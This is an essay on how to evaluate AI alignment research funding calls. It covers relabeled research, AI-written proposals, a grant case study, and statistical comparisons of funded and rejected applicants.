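Most of the evidence on how scientists respond to funders comes from outside AI. Grit Laudel interviewed experimental physicists at Australian and German universities for *The art of getting funded* and found that they adapted their research to the available funding, which affected its content, including its quality and how innovative it was. Their strategies differed by country, and between top scientists and others. *Researchers' responses to their funding situation* (Laudel, 2023) later separated adapting the content of research from strategies for acquiring and using resources, but concluded that all of these affect the research itself. A researcher who only means to change the label may therefore end up changing some of the work too.

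*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compares Danish biomedical researchers in privately funded research centers with those in an ordinary department of the same university, and reports that the researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt their research.

Nanotechnology is a closer parallel, because the new label came with a great deal of new money. A scientist writing in Slate (2016) recalled a colleague calling the word "a 14-letter fast-track to funding", and still met scientists who privately admitted that it was a convenient name for what they had been doing for years. This is one well-placed observer's anecdote, but it suggests that researchers will admit to relabeling in private when they wouldn't in a paper. An evaluator of an alignment call could therefore use confidential interviews to ask about relabeling.

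*Field Expansion and Contraction* (Grodal, 2018) follows five communities involved in nanotechnology from the early 1980s to 2005. Futurists and government officials first widened the field's boundaries to attract resources. The money then drew in scientists, entrepreneurs and service providers who claimed to belong, and the futurists and officials eventually narrowed the boundaries again. Futurists and officials, as well as applicants, therefore stretched the label. Alignment's boundaries could shift in the same way, which is another reason for an evaluator to use one definition throughout.

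A label that people adopt for money can also last. Rip and Voß observe in *Umbrella Terms* that nanotechnology became an established field under that name, while sustainability research did so only partly, because several labels competed. None of these studies reports the proportion of grants that went to relabeled work, which is the figure an evaluator of an alignment call would most want.

### Comparing the research with its description

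An evaluator can start by comparing the proposal with the applicant's papers from the years before the call, noting for each planned experiment whether the applicant had already done something similar or named it as future work. The five earlier outputs that Alignment Project applicants listed are convenient to read first, but applicants chose them to look relevant, so the evaluator needs the other papers too.

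The Alignment Project also has two versions of each successful proposal. Applicants first described their project in up to 500 words, and those on the shortlist then spent about four weeks refining it with a research sponsor. The call probably altered the research if the experiments changed between versions, but if only the rationale changed, the sponsor helped the applicant write a better proposal.

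Comparing funded projects with applicants' earlier papers can miss plans that the applicants never published. A researcher who decided to change direction a year before the call will seem to have changed because of it. An experiment proposed as future work in an old paper may look like a continuation even if no one else would have funded it.

Once the grantees publish, the evaluator can check whether the substance of their papers changed as much as the wording. Here are two invented researchers, each with ten papers before the call and ten after it.

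| | Dev before | Dev after | Elena before | Elena after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that mention alignment | 0 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Share of references that are to alignment papers | 1% | 3% | 1% | 22% |
| Papers using a dataset new to the researcher | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Dev has mostly changed his abstracts, while Elena has changed what she reads and tests. A search for the word "alignment" would make Dev's change look larger than Elena's.

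The evaluator can compare code in the same way, but these measures work badly for some researchers. Theorists may have no datasets or code, and an experimenter can answer a new question with old software. New datasets can also reflect a change across the whole field, such as the move from image recognition to language models, so the evaluator needs a comparison group here too.

Timing gives another clue. A study usually takes months, so if a researcher's abstracts start to mention alignment within weeks of a call, the experiments behind them were probably already finished. An increase in mentions a year after the call could reflect either new research or new wording. If the word disappears when the grant ends, the researcher may have used it only to get funding, but someone who did real alignment work and couldn't find further funding would show the same pattern. If the evaluator also tracks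 methods and finds that they stayed constant while mentions of alignment rose and fell, relabeling is the more likely explanation.

### Proposals written with AI

Language models have made it much easier to change a proposal's wording. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied applications to the NSF and to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research. The data included every application from two large universities for 2021 to 2025, including rejected ones, and the public abstracts of all awards. The paper used word choice to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or altered. Use rose sharply from 2023, but unevenly. Many abstracts showed almost none, while another group clustered at around 10 to 15 percent.

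When the same researcher used more AI in a proposal, it tended to be closer to what the agency had recently funded. Qian and colleagues used software that represents a text's content as numbers to measure how far each abstract was from the previous year's awards, then ranked the abstracts from least to most distinctive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of AI use was associated with a fall in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and about 4 among NIH awards.

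To test whether AI had only smoothed the prose, they had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the science. The abstracts' average distinctiveness hardly changed. They took this as a sign that the ideas themselves were converging, but stressed that their results were correlations. For example, researchers may rely more on AI when they apply in a popular area that they know less well.

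This is fairly encouraging for evaluators who want to compare proposals with earlier papers, because this kind of software seems able to match content even when the prose has been polished. But relabeling changes more than the prose. An applicant who asks a language model to explain why a robustness project matters for alignment gets an abstract with different content, even if every experiment stays the same. Qian and colleagues did not test that case, and the software could easily classify a new rationale as new research.

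Writing a convincing alignment rationale used to require some reading in the alignment literature, so it was weak evidence that the applicant had taken an interest in the field. Now anyone can use AI to produce one in minutes, with references. Evaluators should therefore give less weight to wording and more to experiments that make sense only if the researcher is really studying alignment. The evidence on whether AI-written text wins more grants is mixed. At the NIH, high AI use was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of success than low use, but there was no significant difference at the NSF.

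### Judging papers without the framing

An evaluator can also remove each paper's framing (the title, abstract, introduction and acknowledgments) and ask experts to judge only the methods and results. The experts would read grantees' papers from before and after the call, mixed in random order with papers by similar researchers, and say whether each one helps with a stated alignment problem. A second panel would judge the complete papers.

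Suppose the panel that reads complete papers classifies as alignment 42 percent of the grantees' earlier papers and 70 percent of their later ones, a rise of 28 points. The panel that sees only methods and results classifies 40 percent and 45 percent as alignment, a rise of 5 points. Most of the apparent change would then come from how the papers were framed.

Removing the framing can also remove part of the contribution. In a theoretical paper, the main new idea may be the argument for why a theorem applies to AI oversight, and an expert who sees only the proof would miss it. Experts in a small field may also recognize who wrote the paper.

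In 2024, *Safetywashing* applied a related check to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. It scored several dozen models on general capability, then measured how closely their results on safety benchmarks correlated with that score. For many benchmarks, the correlation was strong. On those benchmarks, a researcher could improve a model's safety score just by making the model more capable. The paper called presenting such gains as progress on safety "safetywashing".

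The warning is still useful, but those correlations describe the models of the time, and the check is a limited test of relabeling. A high correlation means that a benchmark doesn't separate safety research from general gains in capability, but the property it measures can still matter for safety. Even a perfect safety benchmark wouldn't show whether a project existed before its grant.

All these tests will misjudge some projects. Suppose 15 of a call's 60 projects are relabeled, and that the tests together flag 80 percent of those (12 projects) and, wrongly, 20 percent of the other 45 (9 projects). Of the 21 flagged projects, 9 are innocent, so it would be unfair to publish their names. But an evaluator who knew the error rates could still recover the total:

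(21 − 0.2 × 60) ÷ (0.8 − 0.2) = 15 relabeled projects.

To learn the error rates, the evaluator would need some projects whose history is known for certain, perhaps from confidential interviews.

### The Energy Conserving Descent grant

Enough papers are public to try comparing the project funded by Silverstein and Ganguli's Alignment Project grant, which tests Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), with earlier work. The UK AI Security Institute openly credits ECD to Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca, so nobody concealed the project's history.

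ECD is an optimizer, a procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training to reduce its loss, a measure of error. Ordinary optimizers behave like a ball that rolls downhill and comes to rest because of friction. ECD has no friction. Instead, the ball grows heavier as the loss falls, so it slows down and spends most of its time where the loss is low. If the motion is chaotic enough to explore the possibilities thoroughly, the probability of ending up at a particular set of parameters Θ is proportional to

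(F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2),

where F is the loss, F₀ is a guess at the lowest achievable loss, d is the number of parameters, and η is a setting that the user chooses. A larger η concentrates the results at lower losses. This formula is what makes the outcome of training more predictable.

Silverstein and De Luca introduced energy conserving descent (ECD) in 2022, three years before the call. *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (2023) already claimed "analytic control of the distribution of results" in its abstract. *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference* (De Luca, Nachman and colleagues, 2025) applied ECD to particle physics, where random differences between training runs can limit the precision of a measurement. On data from one collider experiment, ECD's average error was 0.00148, compared with 0.00259 for a tuned version of Adam, a standard optimizer.

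The grant is titled "Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking for improving AI predictability". De Luca and colleagues had already described their aim as "precision optimization", mentioned experiments on language models, and suggested in a footnote that symmetries might sometimes hinder the method. Someone who compared only titles and phrases would probably conclude that the whole project was old.

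The symmetry-breaking part appeared in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026). Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, contain parts called attention heads, whose parameters can rotate in certain ways without changing the model's output. Under ECD, some of the motion is wasted on these rotations. The researchers added random numbers to the attention calculation, drawing new ones for each batch of training data, so that the rotations would change the output.

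They tested this on models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. ECD's best loss fell from 3.93 to 3.35, close to the 3.33 of SOAP, an optimizer that uses more memory. With a more common activation function (another component of the network), the loss was already lower, and the change improved it by only about 0.03. The change produced no statistically significant improvement on logic puzzles.

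| Part of the funded plan | What the public papers already contain |
|---|---|
| Test ECD at meaningful scale | Small tests, with larger ones named as future work |
| Check whether the attention change speeds up training and improves performance | A first test on small models |
| See whether training can favor complex, aligned solutions over simpler, misaligned ones | No comparable experiment |

The first two parts continue earlier work. The third appears to be new, and it needs more than the existing theory. The formula above depends only on the loss, so it doesn't favor an aligned solution over a misaligned one with the same loss. Silverstein and Ganguli would have to find another way to steer the result toward the aligned solution.

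The attention change also shows that the same research can be honestly described in two ways. Silverstein and colleagues introduced it as a way to make training more efficient and models easier to interpret, and wrote that better architecture and training would "further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence". The institute presents the same line of work as a step toward safer outcomes. Both descriptions could be true. Searching the paper for the keyword "alignment" would be misleading, because in the paper it means that two vectors point in the same direction.

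The dates and acknowledgments suggest that the attention change did not depend on the grant. The paper is dated 2 February 2026, nearly five months after the application deadline and a few weeks before the UK government announced the awards. Its acknowledgments list the Simons Foundation's programs and Berkeley's Miller Institute, but not the Alignment Project. However, Alignment Project applicants were due to hear decisions in November, so the prospect of a grant may have encouraged the work.

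Other ECD research continues without alignment money. *Classical and Quantum Speedups for Non-Convex Optimization via Energy Conserving Descent* (2026), a theoretical paper by a different team that thanks Silverstein for discussions, acknowledges the NSF, the US Office of Naval Research and Stanford programs. But theoretical work costs much less than training large models. Silverstein and colleagues said limited resources had kept their samples small, and the Alignment Project offers computing power, so the larger tests may well have needed the grant.

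The study of aligned solutions is the part most likely to be new work, but this is uncertain. Ganguli was already listed as a recipient, under interpretability, when Open Philanthropy gave $15.7 million to projects on deep learning and alignment. He might have proposed the study to another alignment funder, or the two might have planned it before the call opened.

The grant's code may well resemble the 2023 version of the optimizer in the GitHub repository for *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* even if the research is new, because anyone studying aligned solutions with ECD would sensibly reuse an existing optimizer. Research plans, requests for computing time and applications to other funders from before the call opened would be more useful evidence. The budget would also help, because it would show whether most of the money pays for the larger tests or for the study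 of aligned solutions.

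## Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones

Rejected applicants give an evaluator some evidence of what grantees might have done without the money, because they wanted to do similar research and applied to the same call but did not get the grant. But comparing everyone who won with everyone who lost usually overstates the effect of the funding, because reviewers try to pick the strongest applicants, and strong researchers tend to do well whether or not they win a particular grant.

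Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2009), in *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals*, ran into this problem with 370 psychology applications to a Dutch research council. They calculated each applicant's h-index separately for papers from the three years before the application and papers from the three years after it. The h-index is the largest number h for which an applicant has h papers with at least h citations each.

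| Psychology applicants | Number | Average h-index before | Average h-index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 119 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All rejected | 251 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Rejected, with the best earlier citation rates | 119 | 4.1 | 3.5 |

The funded psychologists led the rejected ones by 1.0 before they received any money and by 0.7 after the decisions, so the later lead alone doesn't show that the grants helped. They also trailed the best-cited rejected applicants at both times. An evaluator could make the same 119 grants look helpful or useless by choosing a different group of rejected applicants for the comparison.

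The most-cited rejected applicants aren't a fair comparison either, since Bornmann and colleagues selected them for their past citations, and reviewers may have had good reasons to turn their proposals down. Near-miss applicants, whose scores fell just below the funding line, are a better comparison group, but evaluators have to find out what they did next. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) points out that studies of peer review typically have scores for every application but outcomes only for the funded ones.

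### Either side of the funding line

Whether a borderline applicant gets funded depends a lot on luck, since a different reviewer or a slightly larger budget could have reversed the result. In 2009, an American stimulus law let one institute within the NIH fund 165 research grants that its ranking would normally have ruled out, alongside 458 that met the usual line. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, a comparison of the two groups found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar, though it didn't prove that the groups were equally good. Open Philanthropy's top-up to the 2015 alignment call also helped pay for about eight projects that had been below the bar, but that is too few for a useful comparison.

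Regression discontinuity relies on this luck near the line. The evaluator fits one line to the outcomes of rejected applicants and another to those of funded applicants, then measures the gap between them at the cutoff:

Y = α + τD + β(S − c) + γD(S − c) + ε

Y is the outcome, such as the months an applicant spends on alignment in the two years after the decision. S is the applicant's score and c is the cutoff. D is 1 for funded applicants and 0 for rejected ones. The terms with β and γ let outcomes rise with the score, at a different rate on each side of the cutoff, and ε covers everything else. The estimated effect of the grant is τ, the jump in the outcome at the cutoff.

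In an invented example, funded applicants spend an average of 12 months on alignment and rejected applicants spend 5, so comparing the averages gives an estimated grant effect of 7 extra months. Regression discontinuity compares the fitted lines for the two groups at the cutoff, where they are at 9 and 7 months, so its estimate is 2 extra months.

The method assumes that, without any grants, outcomes would have changed smoothly with the score. This fails if a panel lifts its favorites just over the cutoff. An evaluator can look for a cluster of scores just above the cutoff and check whether applicants on either side of it already differed before the decision. In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) made both checks on junior scientists who had applied for NIH grants. They found no significant difference between narrow winners and near misses in 11 characteristics,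 including earlier publications and years of experience. In their preprint, they also reported no significant jump in the number of applicants at the cutoff.

The evaluator must also choose how far from the cutoff to look. With a wide band of scores, a straight line may fit badly, and a curve may look like a jump. A narrow band avoids this but leaves fewer applicants to compare.

Funders often depart from their rankings, for instance to balance topics. Evaluators then use a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides one jump by another:

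effect = jump in the average outcome at the cutoff ÷ jump in the share of applicants funded at the cutoff

Suppose 20 percent of applicants just below the cutoff get funded, and 80 percent of those just above it do. A jump of 2 months in the outcome at the cutoff then implies an effect of 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3 months per grant. This estimate applies only to applicants whose funding depended on which side of the cutoff they fell, and it is valid only if crossing the cutoff affected them solely through the grant.

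### What the method has found in other sciences

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, applied the method to NIH grant applications from 1980 to 2000. They found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent, which implies that the researchers would have published about 14 papers without it. Jacob and Lefgren thought the effect was probably small because many rejected applicants had found other funding. If so, the small effect doesn't mean the money was useless to the people who received it.

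*The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) studies Norway, where other money is harder to find because the Research Council of Norway is the main funder for every scientific discipline. Using 13,474 applications from 6,665 researchers, it estimates that a grant added 5.1 articles in the second to fourth years after the application, or 57 percent of the average for unfunded applicants.

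This effect is much larger than the American one, but it is fragile. When Adda and colleagues also adjusted for the year of application, the estimate fell to 1.2 articles, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2.5 to 5.0. Their preferred figure leaves out this adjustment, but the adjusted figure deserves at least as much weight because publication habits and the chance of winning can both change from year to year. They also lacked full records of which panel had judged each application, so they had to estimate the cutoffs. Crossing an estimated cutoff raised the chance of funding by only about 23 percentage points. An alignment funder could avoid this problem by recording its cutoff when it makes the awards.

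Other results vary just as widely. Adda and colleagues report that the economist Ina Ganguli found that emergency grants to Soviet scientists after the collapse of the USSR more than doubled their publications and kept some of them in science. Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, detected no significant effect on productivity or quality near the cutoff for European Research Council grants. A Russian study, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, also found no effect when it compared funded and rejected medical researchers and adjusted for their earlier articles.

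Grants seem to matter more where researchers have fewer alternatives, which fits Jacob and Lefgren's explanation. But these programs also differ in size, field and period covered, so the pattern is only suggestive.

These percentages don't carry over directly to alignment calls, because the studies counted papers on any subject. A grant could leave a mathematician's total output unchanged and still move half of it into alignment. To measure that shift, an evaluator would use the same method to compare the share of each applicant's papers that are about alignment.

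Studies that analyze calls on set topics separately from open ones have found conflicting results. Adda and colleagues describe a Dutch technology funder whose calls on set topics had a significant effect on publications, while its open program did not. In Norway, open programs had a larger effect than those on set topics on publications weighted by journal influence, but not a significantly larger effect on the number of articles.

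### Near misses who leave and near misses who stay

Wang and colleagues followed 561 narrow winners and 623 near misses for ten years. Narrowly missing funding once early in a career raised the chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by an estimated 12.6 percentage points. The near misses who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners. In the first five years, 16.1 percent of their papers were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3 percent for narrow winners.

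Part of the explanation could be that the weaker near misses had quit. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners with many papers but few highly cited ones until the same share of each group remained. They found that the near misses still did better, and concluded that the setback itself had probably improved some people's work.

For a funder who wants more research, applicants who left the field matter as much as those who stayed. Suppose, for illustration, that 85 percent of narrow winners and 74 percent of near misses stayed active. If each active researcher published the same number of papers, the near misses as a group would publish about 13 percent fewer papers but still produce about 5 percent more highly cited ones. An evaluator who followed only the applicants still working on alignment would miss the difference in total papers, so anyone who left should stay in the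 data with an output of zero.

The NIH grants averaged $1.3 million over five years, yet near misses who remained active received only $0.29 million less NIH money per person than narrow winners during that time. Many had presumably won another NIH grant soon afterwards. Wang and colleagues also found that near misses had not received more money from other agencies than narrow winners, so their main substitute for the grant they missed was probably a different NIH grant.

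It is unclear how far the benefit of an early setback extends beyond the NIH. *Matthew effects and early-career setbacks in research funding* describes an attempt to repeat the analysis with more than 80,000 applications to seven funders. The initial results gave some support to the Matthew effect, in which early winners go on to win more grants, but cast some doubt on the benefit of losing. Luxembourg's FNR, one of the funders, reported no sign of an early-setback effect among 1,263 applications. But Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study* (2025) reported that in the Research on Research Institute's larger study, of over 100,000 applications, researchers who narrowly missed funding were often cited more than those who won the first time. These findings all concern early-career researchers, and established ones may react differently.

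### The missing comparison in AI safety

AI safety training programs already hold most of the data this method needs. All 17 in Laura Thomas-Walters's 2026 audit reject a large majority of their applicants, score them numerically and have their contact details. Yet none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey they used to support their claims about outcomes, and none had set its measures of success before a cohort began. The funders running the large alignment calls don't seem to have published such a comparison either.

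Thomas-Walters proposed a cheap study in which each program would retrieve its past scores and look up what applicants just above and just below its cutoff did next. The main outcome would be whether they were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Most of the data would come from LinkedIn and conference proceedings, so nobody would have to fill in a survey. Because applicants gave their data for another purpose, a program would need their consent or a documented legal basis, and would publish nothing about individuals.

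The idea depends on scores near the cutoff being partly noise, and there is some evidence that they are. Thomas-Walters cited a senior researcher's comparison of early and later ratings of promise for 60 junior AI safety researchers. The changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale, and one of the two strongest performers had at first seemed below average.

Ryan Kidd of MATS raised the problem of urgency, mainly in reply to another commenter who suggested choosing fellows at random from the best applicants. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and thinks every cohort counts. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, so a random draw could waste the best mentors' time or drive them away. The most important results, such as new research organizations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

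These are serious objections to a randomized trial, but, as Thomas-Walters replied, they barely apply to the study of old records, which would leave admissions alone and could use cohorts that finished years ago. Since Kidd values MATS mainly for speeding up careers, Thomas-Walters suggested measuring the time until each applicant's first safety job. This would capture accelerated work that a yes-or-no outcome at eighteen months could miss.

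A commenter who had worked with ML4Good objected instead that its courses are run mostly for the three or so best participants, who may later have more impact than the other dozen combined, and that a comparison at the cutoff includes none of them. Thomas-Walters, replying to someone else who had made a similar point, argued that the best applicants are also the most likely to have entered AI safety without help. Either could be right, but regression discontinuity can't show which, because no applicants similar to the best ones were rejected. Likewise, if a funding call's top grant goes to an established laboratory, comparing borderline applicants won't measure that grant's effect.

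Another commenter worried that a program could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was favorable. Thomas-Walters recommended that programs publish their outcome definitions and analysis plan before anyone sees the data. Ideally, the person looking up careers wouldn't know who got in.

Small cohort size is harder to fix. The audit put LASR Labs at 12 to 16 participants per cohort, ARENA at 30 and MATS at 60, although Kidd described a typical MATS cohort as over 100. With so few people, a study could easily miss a real effect, and readers might wrongly conclude that the program doesn't work.

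### What the Alignment Project's applicants could show

The Alignment Project has a similar problem with numbers. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, which leaves 41 rejected after shortlisting. Suppose an evaluator records whether each of the 101 lead applicants is working on alignment two years after the decision, and that about half of them are. A simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of

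2.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/60 + 1/41)) ≈ 0.28,

or 28 percentage points. The 2.8 comes from adding 1.96, for the usual 5 percent significance test, to 0.84, for 80 percent power. If the grants raised the share by 15 points, which would be a respectable result, the study would probably find nothing significant.

An effect must be even larger for regression discontinuity to detect it. Funded applicants have higher scores by design, so the analysis has to separate the effect of the grant from that of the score. If scores follow a bell curve with the cutoff near the middle, the correlation between funding and score is about 0.8. That multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.64), or roughly 2.75. The smallest detectable difference grows by the square root of that, from 28 points to roughly 47. To produce a detectable effect, the grants would have to raise the share working on alignment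 from, say, 27 percent to 74 percent.

A finer outcome makes smaller differences detectable. If the evaluator measures alignment share, and its standard deviation is 30 points, the smallest detectable difference falls to about 17 points for the simple comparison and 28 for regression discontinuity. Adjusting for what applicants were doing before the call would reduce both further.

The Alignment Project may also have no single cutoff. In its guidance for applicants, the UK AI Security Institute said that each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria, so one might fund a project that the others had ranked low. The evaluator would then need each funder's scores, or have to use the fuzzy method with an average score, which would make the estimate even less precise.

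The institute also applied an earlier cutoff, when it shortlisted 101 of more than 800 proposals. With that many applicants, and the same assumptions about scores and outcomes, a study could detect an effect of shortlisting as small as about 19 points. But only some shortlisted applicants won grants. If shortlisting raised a borderline applicant's chance of a grant by 40 points, the grant itself would need an effect of about 48 points (19 ÷ 0.4) to be detectable. Shortlisted applicants also got help from their research sponsors, which could have drawn some of them into alignment even if they lost. This would violate the assumption that shortlisting affects outcomes only through the grant.

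### Pooling calls and drawing lots

Evaluators could combine several calls to get more applicants. They would subtract each call's cutoff from its scores, so that zero always marks the funding line, and compare applicants only with others in the same call. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50 percent, with equal numbers funded and rejected, they would need roughly these totals:

| True effect of a grant | Applicants needed for a simple comparison | Applicants needed for regression discontinuity |
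|---|---|---|
| 30 points | 90 | 240 |
| 20 points | 200 | 540 |
| 10 points | 780 | 2,160 |

Detecting a 20-point effect with regression discontinuity would take about five shortlists the size of the Alignment Project's. They would have to come from different funders, since the UK AI Security Institute has said it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. Coefficient Giving, with more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, could probably contribute the most data, if its staff kept scores for the applicants they rejected. The drawback of pooling is that it would average effects that may be quite different, such as those of a £50,000 grant to a student and a £1 million grant to a laboratory.

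A partial lottery would produce better evidence from the same number of people. Reviewers fund the clearest winners, reject the weak proposals and draw lots among the rest. Evaluators can then fairly compare winners and losers of the lottery directly, without losing precision by having to separate the effect of the grant from that of the review score. If a call funded 30 of 60 middling proposals by lottery, evaluators could detect a difference as small as about 36 percentage points. Pooling three such rounds would reduce that to about 21.

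Some funders already award grants by lottery, mainly for fairness or cost. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013, and the British Academy began trialling one for its small research grants in 2022. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*, surveyed applicants to the New Zealand scheme. Of those who replied, 63 percent found a lottery acceptable for these grants and 25 percent did not. The public results from such lotteries mostly cover their acceptability and who applies, and don't seem to include an estimate of how much research the winning grants added. Times Higher Education noted calls for more funders to try random draws, so better evidence may come.

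Some commenters on Thomas-Walters's audit thought it unfair to leave a strong candidate's place to chance at a critical point in their career. Another replied that the ranking among the best applicants is probably mostly noise, so a lottery announced in advance could be at least as fair. The reply is persuasive for the middle group, where reviewers can't reliably tell proposals apart. It is weaker for a proposal that every reviewer ranked first, which a partial lottery would fund outright.

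### What losers do next

Rejected applicants may get funding elsewhere, in which case even a perfect lottery compares a funded group with a partly funded one. A Dutch study of grants for young researchers to work abroad, *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance*, found that rejected applicants were as likely to stay in academia as winners, apparently because they found other ways to start a career.

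Suppose winning an alignment grant leads to 2 more months of alignment research than losing, and half of the near misses find other money for the same project. The 2 months fairly estimate what this grant added for a borderline applicant, but they understate the effect of having the money, which is 4 months (2 ÷ 0.5, the same division as in the fuzzy method). They can also understate the gain to the field if the other funders would otherwise have spent their money on different alignment projects. An evaluator should therefore find out who paid for the rejected applicants' work, as Wang and colleagues did with grant databases and acknowledgments.

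A more basic limit is that the method estimates the effect of winning, not the effect of the call's existence. Losing can also change people's plans. A Dutch study compared early-career applicants just above and below the funding line, and The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* reported that those who lost were less likely to apply for other grants. Some rejected alignment applicants might likewise give up on the field, and others might become interested while writing the proposal and carry on without the money.

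Here are two invented cases, in months of alignment research per person over the next two years.

| | Wins | Loses | No call | Winning compared with losing | Effect of the call on a winner | Effect of the call on a loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing discourages people | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 9 | −2 |
| Applying attracts people | 14 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The call helps funded applicants equally in both cases, but regression discontinuity would estimate an effect of 11 months in the first and 6 in the second. The call would look almost twice as effective in the first case because it discouraged the applicants it rejected.

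The effects on rejected applicants can easily outweigh the effects on winners, because there are so many more of them. If the Alignment Project's 60 winners each did 9 more months of alignment research, that would add 540 months. The project rejected more than 740 other applicants. If each of them did just one month less alignment research as a result, the call would have reduced the total.

Comparing funded applicants with rejected ones can't show whether a call created new alignment research or redirected existing work, however many applicants the evaluator has. The evaluator also needs a third group of similar researchers who never applied, and records of what everyone was working on before the call opened. The rejected applicants' publication histories would then show whether they had moved toward alignment or away from it.

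## How much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic

A scientist who moves to a new topic has to learn its literature, may have to buy equipment, and gives up questions they chose for themselves. The *switching cost* is what the scientist loses by moving, or the money it takes to get them to move. If it is high, a funding call on a new topic will mostly attract people who already work on it or close to it. Nobody seems to have estimated the switching cost for alignment, so the evidence here comes from medicine and other sciences.

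### The price of a small change

Scientists can propose almost any kind of medical research to the NIH's open competitions, but the agency also sets money aside for targeted calls on particular topics. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much funding it takes to change a scientist's direction. Roughly 140,000 scientists might have applied. The data contain 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, and about 11,000 of them, or 5.5 in every 10,000, led to an application.

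To measure how close a call was to a scientist's earlier work, Myers compared its text with the scientist's publications. The formula is one that the US National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles:

similarity of a and b = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/f(j)).

The sum runs over all topics j. The frequency f(j) is how often a topic occurs in the whole literature, and λ(j, x) increases with how often document x mentions it. Each document's weight contains √(1/f), so multiplying the two weights gives 1/f, and a shared topic that is ten times rarer adds ten times as much to the score. Two papers' score therefore barely rises if they both mention mice, but rises much more if they are both about Zika vaccines.

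The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that larger budgets attracted applicants, but scientists' similarity to a call had a much stronger effect on whether they applied. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times as large an effect as being at the 80th percentile.

To put a price on similarity, Myers modeled the decision to apply. In simplified form,

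chance of applying = F(similarity) + G(purse) + δ × (expected rivals) + other features of the call and the scientist,

where the purse is the total money available in the call. Rivals belong in the equation because a large purse attracts more of them, which makes each applicant less likely to win. But Myers couldn't observe how many rivals a scientist expected, and the number who actually applied is a poor substitute. If a call has some appeal that the data don't record, many scientists will apply, and the model will wrongly suggest that they enjoy competition. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from their similarity to the call and the call's features, then added up the predictions for everyone else.

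In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers also tried several ways of scoring similarity, such as using a scientist's closest paper, their average paper or only their recent work. In the four versions that allowed for rivals and measured both similarity and the purse in standard deviations, similarity had three to six times the purse's effect.

Myers's main estimate is that scientists are indifferent between a project one standard deviation closer to their past work and an average project with four times the expected funding. The appendix shows how small that step is. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, the closer project would be something like a dengue vaccine trial in the same species, and the average one something like a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, also tested in rhesus monkeys.

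Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a funder could quadruple it with larger grants or better odds. The abstract of Myers's 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the fourfold increase at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract says only that a small change requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation", so the fourfold figure is safer to quote than the dollar amount.

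The estimate may be somewhat too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in what the agency funds, and the director of one NIH institute said that one purpose of the calls is to open up neglected fields. If the NIH offers more money for topics that scientists dislike for other reasons, scientists will appear less responsive to money than they are.

First-year NIH awards under targeted calls were about 9 percent larger than comparable open awards, or about 22 percent larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. If the fourfold estimate is even roughly right, premiums this small can pay for only a tiny change of direction. An alignment call with similar switching costs would therefore redirect little effort. Most of its winners would continue research they were already doing, and some would relabel it to meet the call's terms, which is easier than changing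 topics.

### Why targeted grants can still be good value

Targeted calls can be worth the money even when switching costs are high. Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, using 4,949 targeted applications and 29,488 open ones. Before the funding decision, both groups of applicants had published an average of about 17 papers as first or last author. Afterwards, the targeted applicants published an average of 10.3 and the open applicants 9.0.

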